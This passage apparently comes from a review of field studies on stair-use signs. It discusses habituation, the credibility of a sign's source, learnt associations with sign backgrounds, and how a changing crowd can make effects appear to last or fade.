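If people stop noticing a familiar sign, its effect should fade while it is still on display. A long study by Kerr and colleagues in a US office building with 664 occupants fits this expectation. They redecorated the stairwell, then added artwork, motivational signs and finally music. Stair use was higher than at the start during the first three months of the signs and again during the last two months of the music, though the music itself may explain the second rise.

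At a hospital in Australia, Marshall and colleagues put up a sign and footprints on the floor for two weeks, removed them for two weeks, and put them back for another two. The first display raised the odds of taking the stairs by 5%, and the second had no detectable effect. Two weeks after the second removal, the odds were 24% lower than at the start. Habituation could explain the second display's lack of effect, but it would only have returned stair use to its earlier level, so something else was probably reducing stair use as well.

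In *A longitudinal controlled signage intervention to increase stair use at university buildings*, Muttaqien, Wasityastuti and colleagues (2023) placed two large posters in a university building in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, and compared it with a similar building nearby. The posters had no detectable effect in the third month. The researchers report a 6.7% increase in stair climbing in the sixth month, with the same posters still up.

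That figure is a rise of 0.067 in the ratio of people climbing the stairs to people taking the lift, averaged over two-hour periods. As a share of everyone going up, stair use rose by about two percentage points, from 31.8% to 33.7%.

The researchers attribute the later increase to repetition, which they think may have helped people form a habit. The third-month count also came at a quiet time, when stair use fell in both buildings. They suggest people are more likely to take the lift when it is less busy. Relative to the other building, the estimated effect on the ratio was −0.001 in the third month (95% interval −0.063 to 0.061) and 0.065 in the sixth (0.005 to 0.125). The intervals overlap, so the effect may not have grown, but the study found no evidence of a decline over six months.

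In a US worksite study that Landais and colleagues list, stair use also remained higher a year after the researchers added artwork to the posters, while both were still up. Signs displayed for a long time do not always lose their effect, although the artwork may have mattered more than the posters.

A sign can also fail before anyone gets used to it. *Workplace intervention to promote stair-use in an NHS setting* reports that posters in a British hospital made no difference to stair use across 143,514 observations. Only 7% to 25% of respondents to an accompanying survey had seen the posters.

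### Naming a credible source

People might respond more to a sign if they trust its source. Lee and Walker (2019), in *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?*, tested this in four student halls at a university in Hong Kong. Posters in three of the halls claimed that climbing one step extends life by four seconds. One version credited the *New England Journal of Medicine* and showed a doctor, another credited Facebook and showed a student, and the third named no source. In a separate test, students had rated the journal and the doctor as more credible than Facebook and the student.

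| Poster | Stair use before (%) | Stair use with poster (%) | Change relative to the hall without a poster (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 2.19 | – |
| Medical journal and doctor | 4.26 | 4.01 | +1.6 |
| Facebook and student | 4.60 | 6.15 | +3.4 |
| No source | 3.10 | 3.65 | +2.4 |

All three posters did better than no poster, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Lee and Walker suggest that residents may have trusted any poster the university allowed, overlooked the source, or already believed that stairs were good for them. The picture of a student may also have led residents to think that other students took the stairs.

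Each version appeared in only one hall, so anything unusual about that hall could have affected the result. The estimates also depend heavily on the hall without a poster, where stair use almost halved. Lee and Walker think warmer weather may explain that fall and assume that the other halls would have followed the same trend. If that assumption is wrong, the poster with the medical journal had no benefit, because stair use in its hall fell slightly. The posters were up for only ten weekdays, and the researchers did not count stair use afterwards, so the study can't show whether a credible source makes an effect last longer.

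### How a sign could leave an association behind

Eves and Puig-Ribera treat taking the escalator as a habit, an impulse that a familiar setting triggers. A commuter who has taken the same escalator hundreds of times steps onto it without thinking. A new sign changes the setting and makes some people reconsider. Those who already want to be more active may then take the stairs. If they do this repeatedly in front of the same sign, they may come to associate its appearance with climbing, and just seeing it can later prompt them to climb.

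To test this, the researchers separated a sign's background design from its health message. At an outdoor staircase in Barcelona and a shopping mall in Coventry, large, unfamiliar artworks had no effect on escalator use until the researchers added a message about stairs and heart health.

At Leiden station in the Netherlands, researchers reversed the order. Commuters saw an artwork with the message for five weeks, then nothing for four weeks, then the artwork without the message for three weeks. The table gives stair use, converted from the published escalator figures.

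| Phase at Leiden | Commuters taking the stairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Before | 12.8 |
| Artwork with message | 17.0 |
| Nothing displayed | 14.6 |
| Artwork alone | 16.6 |
| Nothing displayed | 13.9 |

Four weeks after removal, the original effect had shrunk by more than half. Showing the artwork alone then restored most of the effect, but the increase disappeared as soon as the artwork was removed. Eves and Puig-Ribera argue that a conscious memory of the health message would have faded more gradually, so the artwork probably also worked as a cue that people did not need to think about. They estimate that an average commuter had seen the artwork and message together about 19 times, which they consider too few to form a new habit of climbing.

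The result varied by site. At Mundet, an underground station in Barcelona, a plain orange background alone reduced escalator use after being shown with the message for six weeks. At Clot, also in Barcelona, the artwork alone had no detectable effect. Preliminary tests in a British shopping mall and a third Barcelona station also found no effect. The researchers suggest that shoppers may have passed the sign too rarely to learn the association, and that at Clot and the third station, the original message may have left stair use too high for the background to raise it further. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

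The background may also have worked as an ordinary reminder. In Leiden, it carried the logos of the organisations behind the campaign, and a commuter who recognised the design could have recalled the message. Showing a different artwork to people who had seen the same message would help determine whether the learnt design matters or whether any new decoration on the stairs would remind them.

A sign can also influence people after they can no longer see it. *Effects of Environmental Changes in a Stair Climbing Intervention* (2007) reports that a message on one staircase in a mall increased climbing by 190% on that staircase and by 52% on another. The message also increased the number of people walking down. Some shoppers must have remembered the message, or the decision it prompted, when they reached the other staircase.

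### Learning, habituation and a changing crowd

Learning is the most natural explanation for effects that outlast a sign. People may form a habit of taking the stairs, or they may just remember the message for a while. Landais and colleagues cite one study in which new habits took between 18 and 254 days to form, and another in which new gym-goers needed at least six weeks to form one. Most signs in the field studies were up for less time than that. Memory therefore seems a better explanation than habit for effects that lasted after a sign had been up for two or three weeks. It would also explain why the effect at Leiden had partly faded within a month.

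Memory does not explain why such similar signs have such different effects after they are removed. Clot and Mundet stations displayed the same message for the same six weeks. Four weeks after its removal, stair use at Clot was about as high as it had been with the message in place, while at Mundet it had returned to its original level. The backgrounds, the height of the stairs and the passengers differed between the stations, and the count at Mundet was imprecise because it covered only one week.

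Habituation can explain a decline while a sign is still up, as in the US office building, but not a decline after the sign is removed, because people then have no sign to ignore. Removing a sign could even help if people notice it afresh when it returns. The hospital study found no such recovery after two weeks, but stair use there was declining, which makes the result hard to interpret. As with phone prompts, a falling response could also mean that the novelty has worn off, or that people who intended to change have already done so.

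A changing mix of passers-by could make a sign's effect appear to last or fade even if no one changed their behaviour. At the first Berlin count, 56% of passengers were women, and 23.7% of all passengers took the stairs. If 75% had been women, with each sex behaving as before, the overall figure would have been 21.6%. That two-point difference is as large as the entire rise in Yogyakarta. Counting men and women separately removes this error, but observers can't see who is late for work, who is visiting for the first time or who saw last month's sign.

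Turnover also dilutes a lasting effect. Suppose a sign permanently raises stair use from 12% to 18% among the people who see it, and within three months a quarter of them are replaced by newcomers who never saw it. Stair use would then be 16.5%, still well above 12%. Eves and Puig-Ribera estimate that the median commuter at their stations had been making the journey for more than eight months. At that rate, turnover would be too slow to explain the complete return to baseline that Brownell and colleagues saw at a train station, so many of the people who had responded probably stopped taking the stairs. Turnover could matter much more in a shopping mall, where the crowd changes faster.

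Following the same people over time would separate these explanations, but few researchers have done so. Landais and colleagues list a trial by Graham and colleagues that randomised six buildings, with 1,356 employees, and promoted stair use in three of them for two years. At the end, infrared counts and employees' reports both showed more stair use in those three buildings. Garland and colleagues followed 34 residents of affordable housing for over a year and also found an increase. Both programmes added music and art to the stairwells, and the housing programme also slowed the lifts, so neither study isolates the effect of a sign. Neither measured what the same people did after the prompts had gone.
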